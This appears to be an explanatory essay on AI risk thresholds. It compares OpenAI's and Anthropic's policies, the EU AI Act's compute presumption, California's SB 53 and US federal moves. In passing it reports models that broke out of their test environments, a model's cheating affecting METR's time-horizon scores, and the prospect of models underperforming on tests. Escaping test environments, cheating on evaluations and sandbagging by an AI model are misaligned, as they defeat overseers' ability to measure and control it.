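On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Thresholds written before any model came close to them do need updating. The problem is that the company now knows which of its models each new wording would cover.

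The people making the judgement may have changed as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The wording may just be loose, but it gives the group a weaker role than a framework in which it makes the recommendation.

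### Europe's compute threshold

EU legislators chose a threshold that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

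A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

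The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in both directions. A developer over the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is expected to provide evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also decide that a model under the threshold is as capable or as influential as those above it, and can consider capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

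The Commission may make that decision by itself or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's experts in June 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. When they met on 23 November, they were still working out the scope of their first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments. The Commission can decline to designate a model after an alert, though doing so could embarrass it.

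The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It does so by delegated act, a measure it writes that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The figure in the official text is still 10^25.

The EU relies on the code of practice for the details of testing. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

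This rule is stronger than either company's policy because it applies even if the developer has not found that a model has crossed a threshold. The second exception could still excuse many cases while qualified evaluators are scarce. OpenAI's use of "may" about outside experts also seems at odds with the rule, though the published framework is only a summary of a fuller document.

### California and Washington

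California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so the 3.6 × 10^25 model above would face the EU's presumption but not California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that includes their own capability thresholds, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, which makes OpenAI's notice period the longest the law allows.

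Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. Outsiders can therefore enforce the framework, unlike either company's voluntary policy. The fines also give a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework modest. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, so the more ambitious thresholds are in the documents that are harder to enforce.

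SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour compute thresholds over capability tests. The legislature has to pass any change.

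The federal government has changed its term for AI but not yet the legal definition. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order also called for draft legislation within 60 days, by 28 November, to create a federal definition. Until Congress passes such legislation, the existing statutory definition of AI still applies. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people.

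That definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a program that recommends films. An official who calls the same program "super intelligence" is using a phrase that researchers normally reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The change of name is harmless in a press release but could cause confusion in a contract or state law that uses the phrase in the researchers' sense. The order does not change existing regulations or contracts, which limits the confusion for now. The accord signed that day sets no capability threshold either.

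A bill in Congress would ban superintelligence and list "precursor" traits that count as warning signs. A list lets legislators act without agreeing on one definition, but each trait needs a threshold. For example, a hypothetical ban on software that can "improve itself" might cover an ordinary coding assistant that fixes a bug in its own program. Congress would have to amend the statute to correct a badly worded trait.

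### Compute or capability

Compute is attractive as a legal threshold because the developer knows the figure, records of chips and electricity can support it, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming in a test. Using it also does not require agreement on what intelligence is.

But the link between compute and ability weakens over time. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example, then three years later a developer could match the ability of a model at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. A law with a fixed threshold would miss the new model. Meanwhile, as computing power grows, more and more ordinary models would exceed the threshold.

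Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training. The two harness settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games needed no extra training, so they would not change the model's status under a threshold based on training compute.

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they can be disputed at every step. If a law applied to any model with a 50% time horizon of more than 40 hours, Sol's status would depend on how the testers scored its cheating, because METR's three estimates for Sol fell on both sides of that line. The developer could also have influenced the result by giving the testers a weaker harness or less time.

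In 2024 Anthropic gave up tests chosen in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It now relies on a reasoned argument instead. This is probably more accurate, but it removes the protection of having the pass mark in writing before anyone sees the score.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for shared standards that companies must meet before their models cross set levels. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes to base the levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that typically gives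 the actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity takes few resources to measure and reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also has weaknesses, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. Laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and perplexity does not capture gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. OpenAI published perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A shared threshold would need a common set of secret text held by someone other than the developers, which would raise the same questions about ownership that FrontierMath did.

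The EU's arrangement seems the most workable of these. It uses compute to determine which developers must notify the Commission, and evidence about capabilities to settle the hard cases. If the compute threshold is wrong, a developer has to do some paperwork or the Commission has to investigate, and neither has to wait for a new law.

### Speed, legitimacy and lobbying

| Rule | Who can change it | Pace | Outside check on a change |
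|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The board, on a proposal from two officers | Four amendments in 134 days in 2026 | Consultation with the Trust |
| OpenAI's legal framework | The company, with its legal staff in charge | Review at least every 12 months | None before the change; reasons public within 30 days |
| The EU's compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Three months for objections, after drafting | Veto by Parliament or the member states |
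| The rest of the AI Act | Parliament and the member states | 250 days for the 2026 amendments | The ordinary legislative process |
| SB 53's definitions | California's legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2027 | The ordinary legislative process |

Companies can revise thresholds fastest, and speed is useful here. Anthropic fixed the ambiguity about "doubling" within six weeks of publishing it, partly because readers had pointed it out. A legislature could have taken a year to do the same. But nobody outside a company has a vote on its thresholds, including the people a mistake would harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both more or less concede that outsiders should have a say. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, and OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass people.

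The EU's delegated act is a fair compromise between speed and consent, since the Commission can move within months and elected politicians can stop it. Its drawback is that few members of the public will follow a technical measure about floating-point operations, while every large developer will have staff who do.

Lobbying can also change rules that take a long time to amend. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act began after small firms, start-ups and industry groups complained that parts of it were out of proportion to the risks, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Some of those complaints may well have been fair. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, although Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

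Lobbying over a compute threshold is at least easy to see, because anybody can understand what raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would do. A developer who wants a weaker capability test can argue about prompts, graders and baselines in a meeting of specialists, without any change to the wording of the law. Inside a company, the pressure to weaken a threshold comes from competition and launch dates, and it leaves a record only if the company publishes its reasons, as Anthropic does in its changelog.

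California's Department of Technology must hear from academics, industry, open-source developers and government before it reports on its first review. Its recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and will show whether the department publishes the evidence behind any new threshold.
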